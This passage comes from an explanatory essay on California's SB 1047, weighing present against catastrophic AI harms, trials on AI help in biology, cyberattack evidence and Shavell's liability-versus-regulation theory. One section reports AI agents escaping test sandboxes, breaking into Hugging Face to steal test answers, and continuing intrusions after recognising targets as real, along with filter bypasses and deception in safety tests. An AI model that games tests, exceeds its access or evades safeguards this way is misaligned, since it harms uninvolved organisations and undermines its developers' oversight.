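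Grants are a better measure, because money a foundation gives to one group is not available to another. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It also gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

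So the alarm of 2023 did not cause an immediate collapse in funding for AI ethics. But foundations plan their grants long in advance, and a few large awards are weak evidence about small groups that applied and got nothing. These figures also end in 2023, too early to show a slow shift in donors' priorities.

### What legislators work on

A study of federal policy gives the critics some support. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. It counted how many mentioned each of 24 risks, and how many of those set out clear measures against it. The table shows the results for nine of the risks.

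| Risk | Documents mentioning it | With detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and security flaws | 332 | 73 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and mass influence | 130 | 50 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
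| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Federal officials neglect some present harms, but not present harms as a group. They paid more attention to weapons and cyberattacks than to discrimination, and far more than to jobs or the environment. But they paid more attention to fraud and disinformation, which are also present harms, than to weapons. AI pursuing its own goals, the classic extinction scenario, got no more attention than the environment.

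Hung and colleagues suggest that agencies and lawmakers are avoiding inequality and environmental harm because these issues are divisive and many parties share responsibility for them. Their study left out general laws, which matters for discrimination because civil rights law already forbids much of it. A language model classified the documents, and MIT, which publishes the underlying data, warns that the model tended to overstate how much the documents covered.

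State legislatures have passed far more laws on present harms than on catastrophic ones. According to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, 67 of the 144 state AI laws enacted in 2025 concerned deepfakes, and two set safety rules for frontier models. Chatbots were the most common subject in 2026. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in 34 states.

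Broad bills against discrimination did worse. In 2025 Virginia's governor vetoed one and a Connecticut bill with similar aims stalled, according to IAPP's *US State AI Legislation*. If another subject took their place on legislators' agendas, it was more likely another present harm than catastrophe, because there were many more bills about deepfakes and chatbots.

However, the number of laws passed is a poor measure of how legislators spend their time. A legislature may argue over one frontier model bill all summer, as California did in 2024, and pass ten deepfake bills in an afternoon. Researchers would need to compare hearing schedules, staff hours and lobbying records to find out how much time such a dispute takes from other bills.

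### Can the two concerns help each other?

People who worry about AI often worry about both kinds of harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks that concerned them most for the next five years. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (27 percent), the centralization of power (24 percent), and disinformation and influence (22 percent).

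The two kinds of harm also share some causes. Developers can't fully explain their models' behavior, which makes it hard to find out why software rejected a tenant or whether a model will help a terrorist who phrases a request cleverly. Companies rushing to release a product may skip tests for both bias and dangerous abilities. And if outsiders can't learn what a company knew, they can't easily hold it responsible for either kind of harm.

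Some remedies therefore address both present and catastrophic harms. A law that protects whistleblowers can cover both an engineer who discovers that a hiring tool marks women down and one who discovers that a chatbot gives useful advice on nerve agents. A public register of AI incidents can list wrongful arrests alongside attempted cyberattacks. Research on present harms can also help with catastrophic ones. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) points out that work on making models' decisions understandable, first meant to address social harms, developed into methods for studying more dangerous systems.

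Audits and incident reports can directly address both catastrophic and present harms only if legislators write the law broadly enough to cover both. SB 1047's requirements dealt with critical harm, so victims of discrimination could have benefited only indirectly, for example if the bill had led to more trained auditors or set a precedent.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh draws a stronger connection, arguing that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. In what she calls an *accumulative* catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She contrasts this with a *decisive* catastrophe, in which a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources, ends humanity or ruins its prospects.

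She illustrates the second route with a scenario set in 2040:

1. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have left people unable to agree on basic facts, and surveillance has destroyed their trust in government.
2. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals have taken over millions of insecure household devices.
3. An AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents.
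4. Markets crash and riots break out. Disinformation hampers repairs, governments too busy with their own crises fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse, even if nobody ever builds an AI that turns against people.

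Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the world is now far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies worldwide. But the pandemic also supports the objection, because supply chains and governments recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. She answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and computer simulations. This research plan is sensible, but until someone carries it out, legislators can't use the hypothesis to estimate how much danger a given deepfake adds.

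In this scenario, laws on the two kinds of harm could complement each other. SB 1047 was meant to prevent events like the attack on the power grids, and laws against disinformation and insecure devices would make it easier to recover if prevention failed.

But work on present harms has value beyond its effect on catastrophe. Kasirzadeh herself says that not all social harms have existential implications. A woman who loses a job offer because of biased software has been wronged even if her loss doesn't weaken civilization, and a legislature that ranked harms by their contribution to collapse might put hers near the bottom.

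### Where the remedies diverge

The most direct remedies for the harms at the center of the dispute over SB 1047 have little in common. To check résumé-ranking software for bias, an auditor needs data on each employer's applicants to compare how often the software recommends men and women with similar qualifications. To check whether a model can help someone make a virus, a developer needs biologists to probe it before release. A model that passes one of these tests may still cause the harm that the other is meant to detect.

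States have written separate laws for present and catastrophic harms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists both Colorado's AI Act, which concerned high-risk automated decisions, and New York's RAISE Act, which concerns frontier models.

Separate measures against catastrophic and present harms don't have to compete for resources. SB 1047 would have made developers pay for their own audits, so the money would not have come from a civil rights agency's budget. Competition becomes likely when the same staff handle both. If a state made one office responsible for both hiring software and frontier models, each investigator the office assigned to test models for weapons risks would be one fewer for discrimination complaints.

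Remedies for present and catastrophic harms sometimes conflict. Swoboda and colleagues concede that a developer focused on present harms might put its effort into removing biased and toxic material from its training data, which may do nothing about existential risk. Publishing a full bias audit helps rejected applicants challenge a decision, but the full results of a test for weapons capabilities could help attackers. Outside researchers can study a model for bias more easily if anyone can download it, but the developer then can't recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

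The hardest conflict is over who controls AI. Kasirzadeh thinks preventing a decisive catastrophe calls for centralized oversight, much like the control of nuclear weapons, while accumulative harms call for many regulators watching different parts of society. Centralized oversight could also strengthen the few companies and governments that run the most powerful systems, and centralization of power was the experts' second most common worry. A separate law on deepfakes can't remove that danger, but lawmakers can reduce it by giving courts and independent auditors power over whoever is in charge.

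## How strong is the evidence of catastrophic harm?

Concern about catastrophe may be unfounded even if it does not detract from work on present harms. Lofgren also made this criticism, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Her claim is easier to test in December 2026 than it was in August 2024, because researchers have since run larger experiments and AI systems have broken into the computers of real companies.

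Four kinds of evidence bear on the question:

- Measured capabilities. Researchers give a model a test, such as a set of questions about laboratory problems, and score its answers. Tests are quick and cheap, but a high score doesn't show that a person could put the answers to use.
- Controlled trials of human use. Researchers randomly give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do. This measures what the model adds, although for weapons the researchers have to use harmless substitute tasks.
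- Real incidents. A person, or an AI system acting on its own, does damage outside the laboratory. One incident proves that such a thing can happen, but not how often it will happen or how much worse it could get.
- Disasters large enough to meet SB 1047's threshold for critical harm: mass casualties or, in some categories, $500 million of damage.

### The paper behind Lofgren's claim

Suppose 100 people try to make a dangerous virus using textbooks and the internet, and two succeed. If three would have succeeded with a chatbot as well, the chatbot's marginal risk is one extra success, because two would have succeeded without it.

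The letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats has one footnote to support Lofgren's sentence about scientific evidence. It cites *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who set out a method for estimating marginal risk. They dealt only with open models, which anyone can download and run. Their method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
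2. Find out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defenses, such as the filters that catch fraudulent emails.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm or get past those defenses.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defenses.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against this list. Each study concerned a different misuse, from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and six of the seven skipped or only partly completed some steps. Those six were not enough, on their own, to show that open models had made the world more dangerous, though they were not necessarily wrong.

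They then worked through two cases themselves. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images, because people without special skills could now make them of a particular person, the victims were real, and defenses looked difficult. They found a low marginal risk from the automated search for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use AI to find and repair the same flaws. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully automated this search with an open model.

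This paper supported Lofgren by confirming that research on AI and weapons was thin and that the evidence on deepfakes was stronger. But a lack of good research on a danger doesn't show whether the danger is large or small. Kapoor and colleagues called the research "insufficient" to establish the marginal risk and asked for more of it.

The paper also left out much of what SB 1047 covered. The bill applied to closed models, which people can use only through the developer, as well as open ones. Even if open models are no more dangerous than closed ones, both kinds could still add to the danger. The bill was also meant to cover stronger future models, and Kapoor and colleagues wrote that marginal risk would change as models and defenses improved. Their reassuring judgment about software flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in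 using them, and that progress in AI would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense.

Lofgren was more careful about the evidence than some of her allies. She accepted that the risks of publishing models with dangerous abilities might turn out to justify the bill's precautions, but thought that "current evidence suggests otherwise".

### What people knew in August 2024

The best evidence on biology came from two studies published early that year, one by the research institute RAND and the other by OpenAI. In both, researchers compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. According to Kapoor and colleagues, neither study found that the model significantly increased access to the information needed for a biological attack. They added that information might not be the main obstacle. A language model could accurately describe a pathogen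 that might cause a pandemic, but so could public websites.

These studies tested planning and looking things up, so they could not show whether a model would help someone whose experiment had repeatedly failed. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that early studies like these had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers, and that newer models soon made the results outdated. In a small study, a result that is not statistically significant may mean that the model made no difference, or that there were too few participants to detect a difference.

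Wiener put more weight on how the models were improving. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he quoted an expert who had tested one of the models intensively and said that such tools "had gone from absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". Rapid improvement was relevant to a bill about future models. But this was one person's impression, which Wiener had taken from press coverage, and a model can get much better at answering questions without making a weapon much easier to build.

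The two sides argued less about cyberattacks. When NetChoice and its co-signers called the bill's harms theoretical, they quoted only the clause on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and did not mention the clause on infrastructure. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that attacks on infrastructure were already a risk without open models, so the uncertainty was about how much AI would add to that risk.

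### Stronger safeguards for biology from 2025

In 2025, leading developers found that they could no longer rule out that their models would help beginners make biological weapons. Three of them responded with extra protections, which Bengio and colleagues describe:

- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its tests had not clearly shown that the model crossed the company's danger threshold, but Anthropic couldn't exclude that further testing would.
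- OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking as "high capability" in biology. It called this a precaution, since it too lacked "definitive evidence".
- Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early warning in the company's tests.

The protections included filters that check users' requests and the models' answers for signs of weapons work. They make misuse harder, but researchers have got past such filters, for example by claiming to be doing legitimate research.

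These decisions are better evidence than the warnings Wiener cited in 2024. A company can warn about its future products without giving anything up, whereas filters on a current product may block paying customers who ask innocent questions about biology. Still, failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than demonstrating it. The companies also ran many of the tests themselves, and developers report their results in varying detail or withhold them as sensitive.

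By then, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology procedures. Such scores can overstate how well a model would perform in a laboratory if similar questions were in its training data, or understate its abilities if the testers did not draw them out fully. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

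Controlled studies gave mixed results. In one, described in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, models without safeguards helped substantially more than the internet alone with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues thought larger studies were needed to confirm such findings.

### A trial with 153 beginners

The largest public trial appeared in the same month as their report. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do physical laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, helped fund it.

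The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a virus that doesn't cause disease. Staff told participants what to achieve and how to stay safe, but not how to do the work.

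The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 also had the strongest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had received four hours of training in using AI models. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. The table compares the result with what people had expected.

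| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the researchers when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people succeeded without AI and four with it, a difference that chance easily explains. The researchers and the forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. People who warned that AI was about to turn beginners into virus makers should take this result seriously, because it is the most direct test of that idea so far.

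But the trial can't rule out a sizable effect. With so few successes in either group, it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results lean slightly in favor of the models:

- On the task of growing living cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group. This narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and did reach it.
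- The AI group got further through the work. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group had completed the stage.
- When Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4 times. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI got in the way, to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

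The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required detailed genetic information. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. The groups with and without AI both rated YouTube their most helpful resource, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from a description. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI came to think it was less useful, and the group without it became more convinced it would have helped them.

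Even a modest effect could matter if the possible harm is very large. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in the next ten years and would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, and if AI made the attack 1.4 times as likely, that number would rise by 400. Nobody can put real figures into this calculation yet. The trial measured separate laboratory tasks, and left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into a complete project. If AI doesn't help with one of those, an attacker may still fail at that step.

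The trial also has little bearing on people who already have training. AI might help a microbiologist more than it helps a beginner, because she can ask better questions and tell good suggestions from bad ones, or it might help her less, because she needs less help. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an open dispute among experts.

Finally, the study tested the models of mid-2025, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. By the following summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had models several versions newer. Hong and colleagues warned against using their findings as a worst-case estimate.

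### Specialized biological models

Some of the more worrying results come from models that SB 1047 would probably not have covered. Scientists train specialized models on biological data to design proteins or predict how a mutation will change an organism, usually for far less than the bill's $100 million threshold. Researchers have used one of these models to generate a substantially new virus, although it infects bacteria, not people.

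Many of these models are easy to obtain. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that judged 23 percent of the best-performing biological tools to have high potential for misuse, most of them fully open. Another study found that only 3 percent of 375 tools had any safeguards. A beginner would once have struggled to use such software, but developers are now connecting it to chatbots that take instructions in plain English. This could make a general-purpose model more dangerous than a test of its own knowledge would suggest, though nobody has measured well how much more.

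The *International AI Safety Report* does not discuss any actual biological attack in which AI played a part. It notes that researchers have studied chemical weapons less than biological ones.

### How attackers used AI up to early 2026

The evidence on cyberattacks is much easier to collect. Researchers can test a model on real software without endangering anyone, and companies that sell AI services can see some of what criminals do with them.

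In a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77 percent of the flaws that the organizers had planted in real software. Systems in the contest also found some flaws that nobody had planted. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for the most important decisions.

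Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, concluded that AI had mostly made familiar attacks faster and more numerous, and that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish without human help. In long operations, the systems lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from simple errors.

It is also hard to tell how many attacks AI causes. One security company counted 87 percent more ransomware attacks on industrial organizations than in the year before. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, so these attacks can stop a factory or a utility. Bengio and colleagues thought AI had contributed little to the trend. Some of the growth in recorded attacks may come from better detection.

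Defenders use the same abilities. If a bank's security team can find a flaw before a criminal does, a model that is better at finding flaws makes the bank safer. Which side gains more depends partly on who gets the model first, and an assumption about this was one of those behind Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate of marginal risk in 2024.

By April 2026, Anthropic was trying to give defenders a head start over attackers. It did not publicly release its Mythos model, which it described as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than "all but the most skilled humans". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic gave a preview to companies such as Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organizations, so that they could test and secure their own systems.

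Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, at least for a while. That makes its claim more believable than a warning alone, though a skeptic could still call it good advertising. A group of users reportedly got around the restriction with the login of one member, who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models.

### AI agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an AI agent that had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, could exploit software flaws. To measure the most they could do, it had weakened their tendency to refuse such work and left off the filters it uses on public products.

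The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software around them and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its servers, and took solutions from its database. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI found no sign of any purpose beyond a high score on the test.

OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said it showed that "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". An AI company has reasons to make its models sound powerful, but a break-in at another company is also embarrassing for it. Hugging Face independently discovered and stopped the intrusion before the two companies' security teams were in contact, so the account does not depend on OpenAI alone.

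The *International AI Safety Report* found that nobody had reported a complete real-world attack by an AI system, but this incident makes that finding largely out of date. People had set up the test and removed safeguards, but the models chose the target and carried out a long intrusion against a company that had no part in the test.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. The earliest incidents dated from April. The models were looking for a hidden piece of information, and their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the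 environment.

The three models involved behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, its written reasoning eventually identified the system as real. It carried on each time.
- Mythos 5 put malicious code online, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose systems the model then entered. Its reasoning had considered early on that this might be the real internet and that the act would then be wrong, but went on to treat everything as simulated.
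- An unnamed research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considered the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped. It admitted that three isolated incidents prove little about a trend. The company has an interest in the more favorable interpretation. It was arranging a review by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

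The Hugging Face break-in shows great technical skill, since the models discovered new flaws and combined them. The incidents involving Anthropic's models relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so they are better evidence of how easily a developer can lose track of what its models are doing than of the limits of AI. Anthropic did not notice the earliest incidents for about three months, and the two victims it had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed them either. Other such intrusions may well have gone uncounted.

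Outside testers have found related behavior. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that a British safety evaluation had caught agents based on both companies' models taking unauthorized actions online. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, told the Associated Press that he expected more incidents (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

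All of this happened during testing, before any customer was involved, so rules that cover only the use of finished AI products would not have applied. SB 1047 would have required more testing for dangerous abilities, but in these cases the tests themselves led to the harm, so a developer that tests for such abilities also has to contain them.

### Would these incidents have counted as critical harm?

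The Hugging Face break-in resembles SB 1047's third category, crimes by a loosely supervised model. The models acted with limited human oversight, and a person who knowingly did the same would probably have committed a crime. But the category also requires severe damage, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported any deaths, or losses anywhere near $500 million.

The Anthropic incidents would also have been hard to fit into the third category, which covered only crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Mythos 5 treated its targets as part of a simulation, and a person who honestly believed that might not have had the intent that many computer crimes require. A court would have had to decide how to apply an intent test to a model, and the law offers little guidance on that.

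The infrastructure category fits less well, because a platform for sharing AI models is probably not a system whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the state. An attack on a power grid would involve different equipment, some of it isolated from the internet, and operators who can switch to manual control, so the theft of a set of test answers does not show that AI can black out California.

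The small losses don't prove safety, either. The models in the Hugging Face incident wanted test answers and stole them. It is unknown how much damage they could have done if someone had told them to do as much as possible. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did. That is reassuring about customers who use the company's own service, but not about open models, which an attacker can run on private computers where no developer is watching, and whose safeguards are easier to remove.

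Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) take a similar view of the evidence in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November report for the World Internet Conference. They judge that criminal misuse and risks to critical systems have already caused real harm "to a considerable extent". But they write that the conditions that could set off a disaster remain "insufficiently understood" for catastrophic and existential risks, by which they mainly mean loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous abilities. Most of the harms SB 1047 addressed fall between these two categories, because they involve known kinds of crime on an unprecedented scale.

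### Was "hypothetical" a fair word?

In August 2024, neither side could name a disaster caused with a frontier model, and the best studies had not found that language models gave a would-be biological attacker a significant advantage. Lofgren's phrase "little scientific evidence" was accurate about the state of research but much less accurate about the danger, because the research she cited had concluded that nobody yet knew how large the marginal risk was. The NetChoice letter's phrase "entirely theoretical" went too far even then, because attacks on infrastructure were a known problem and only AI's contribution to them was in doubt.

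As of December 2026, some of the bill's harms are much more hypothetical than others. On biological weapons, models have scored high on tests, but one large trial found that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners no significant benefit. An AI-assisted epidemic is still hypothetical, and so is the claim that a chatbot can enable a beginner to cause one. There is better evidence than in 2024 that models might give useful help to someone with bad intentions, but how much they would help is uncertain and may have changed with the newest models.

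The threat of AI cyberattacks is no longer hypothetical. Criminals have used AI to do most of the work of an intrusion, and AI agents have broken into several organizations that nobody told them to attack. An attack that causes $500 million in damage or a deadly blackout is still hypothetical, and how close to that scale the evidence should come before a state acts is a separate question. But a critic who repeats Lofgren's sentence today would have to exclude cyberattacks or argue that only a completed disaster counts as evidence.

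## What was the case for acting before a catastrophe?

SB 1047's supporters argued that the state should have safeguards in place before anyone used a frontier model to cause a disaster. They did not claim that anyone already had. Newsom agreed that safeguards should come before a disaster, but he vetoed the bill. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office, Senator Scott Wiener promised to keep working on safeguards "while we still have an opportunity to act before a catastrophe occurs".

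### Harm that nobody can undo

The main alternative to a rule that prevents harm in advance is liability, under which whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards. The prospect of paying also gives people a reason to be careful. If a delivery van dents a parked car, the van's owner pays for the repair and nobody is much worse off. But no payment can compensate people killed by an epidemic.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist, added that some decisions are irreversible even before they do harm. *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), a *Fortune* article that Wiener's office helped to arrange, answered Fei-Fei Li's criticism of the bill. Bengio pointed to an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms forbade this, but "now the model is released and we can never go back". He wrote that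 lawmakers could not wait until much stronger models were openly released before acting. His example, a present harm, supports his point well because a developer can't recall a model from the computers of people who have downloaded it.

Irreversibility is a strong reason to check open models and to prevent mass deaths, but a weaker one to check closed models or to prevent the purely financial harms the bill covered. The developer of a closed model can add a filter or switch the model off as soon as it notices a problem. And if a cyberattack does $500 million of damage without hurting anyone, money can in principle make up for most of it.

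### When safety rules work better than lawsuits

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell worked out when a society should rely on lawsuits and when it should regulate in advance. He named four considerations: whether those who create a risk could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, whether they or the regulator know more about the risk, and how much each system costs to run.

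He made the reasoning exact in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983). A company spends an amount *x* on precautions. The more it spends, the lower the probability *p(x)* of an accident, which would do harm *h*. Society does best if the company minimizes the cost of precautions plus the expected harm:

*x + p(x) × h*

A company that faces only liability, and cares only about money, minimizes something else:

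*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the probability that someone sues after an accident, and *y* is the value of the company's assets. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a company can't pay more than it has.

Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm, the company responsible has $10 billion, and there is an even chance that anyone sues. The company then expects an accident to cost it $5 billion. A $50 million precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points would save society $100 million on average, so the company should take it. But the company won't take it, because doing so would save it only $5 million.

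A safety rule removes this problem, because the company must take the precaution however little it owns. But in Shavell's model, the regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard suited to the average. Safe companies then spend too much on precautions and dangerous ones too little. Shavell concluded that it is often best to combine a modest legal minimum with liability, which pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed the minimum. If companies have very few assets or are very unlikely to be sued, liability adds nothing and safety depends on the rule alone.

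### Do the conditions hold for AI developers?

The biggest developers could pay for a disaster at SB 1047's threshold of $500 million. Google could cover that loss many times over, so inability to pay is no reason to regulate it against a disaster of that size. Mass deaths could cost far more. If courts valued a life at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, damages would be $100 billion for an epidemic that killed 10,000 people and $10 trillion for one that killed a million. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* likewise argues that damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance.

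A proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, would make frontier developers jointly liable for any damages that one of them could not pay. This would give each developer a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. Together they might be able to pay $100 billion, but they could not pay $10 trillion.

People harmed by the misuse of a model might not sue its developer, and might lose if they did. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) pointed out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that if a thief uses a model to steal a woman's bank password, she may never learn that AI was involved. If she does, she has to connect the developer's decisions to her loss, and a court may decide that the developer could not have foreseen the thief's misuse. After a catastrophe, investigators would look much harder for the cause, but if the attackers had run an open model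 on their own computers, there might be no record of its use.

This condition fits many present harms better than catastrophic ones. For example, a tenant who doesn't know that software rejected her can't sue. Shavell's reasoning therefore supports the advance checks in AB 2930, the anti-discrimination bill, at least as well as it supports those in SB 1047.

Courts can partly make up for lawsuits that never happen. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, explained that if only one culprit in four has to pay, a court can multiply the damages by four. But that works only if the culprit can afford the larger sum, which brings back the first problem.

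The conditions for regulation that concern knowledge are mostly not met. Shavell extended his model to a case in which the regulator knows something about the danger that companies don't, so a rule can correct companies that underestimate it. Frontier developers generally know more about their models than state officials do. The government may know more about who is trying to build a weapon, but federal agencies hold most of that knowledge, not the state. SB 1047 reduced this problem by having each developer write its own safety protocol, but the attorney general and the courts would still have had to judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

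Administrative costs also tend to favor liability. Shavell (2012) showed that negligence law is cheaper to enforce than regulation because courts examine someone's conduct only after harm occurs. The saving is large when regulators would otherwise have to check millions of drivers, but small when there are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers.

Legal scholars disagreed about whether to rely mainly on regulation or liability. Van der Merwe and his co-authors would choose regulation if they had to pick one, and use lawsuits to fill the gaps. Gabriel Weil replied that liability should lead, because it makes developers bear the risks they now impose on everyone else. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI called SB 1047's rules reasonable but wanted strict liability as well, which would make developers pay for some harms even if they had been careful. The damage from the largest disasters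 would exceed what any company could pay, so a combination seems right for them, and the dispute is over how much to rely on rules set in advance.

### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic wanted them to do much less than the original bill did. On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support SB 1047 if legislators replaced most enforcement before harm with deterrence. Its plan had three parts:

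1. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train must write and publish a safety protocol, but the state may not dictate or enforce its contents.
2. Before any harm occurs, the state may act only if a developer fails to publish or carry out its protocol, lies about it, or creates an imminent catastrophic risk.
3. If a catastrophe happens and a poor protocol contributed to it, the developer shares the liability, even if a criminal used the model.

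Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting their own safety policy, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. The company warned that the state might "simply be wrong" about how to prevent a disaster and lock the whole industry into bad practices. Anthropic called the catastrophes "still hypothetical," as critics often did, but asked for a law against them in the same letter.

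Anthropic also thought its plan would appeal to honest skeptics, who could "choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in" at their own peril. The plan is weakest here, because a skeptical developer that is wrong may lose its business, but other people may lose their lives. Shavell's first condition means the threat of bankruptcy is no greater for a million deaths than for a thousand.

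Wiener told the journalist Garrison Lovely that he was positive about the "bulk" of Anthropic's suggestions but reluctant to accept the central one, a full move away from enforcement before harm (Lovely, 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*). The August amendments compromised by limiting fines before harm but keeping court orders.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Newsom on August 21 that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the company's version. Anthropic (2024) cautiously favored the amended bill but still listed court orders issued before harm occurs as a possible "vector for overreach". It also worried that state rules for auditors might bring back some of the rigidity it had objected to.

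Later events haven't settled the argument. In their 2024 article, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a model creating a computer worm that escapes from a test, and judged that the developer might already be liable under ordinary negligence law. Two years later, models from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and entered other organizations' systems. The threat of lawsuits didn't prevent this. But both companies already had written safety frameworks, so a law requiring them might not have prevented it either.

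### Warnings and promises from inside the industry

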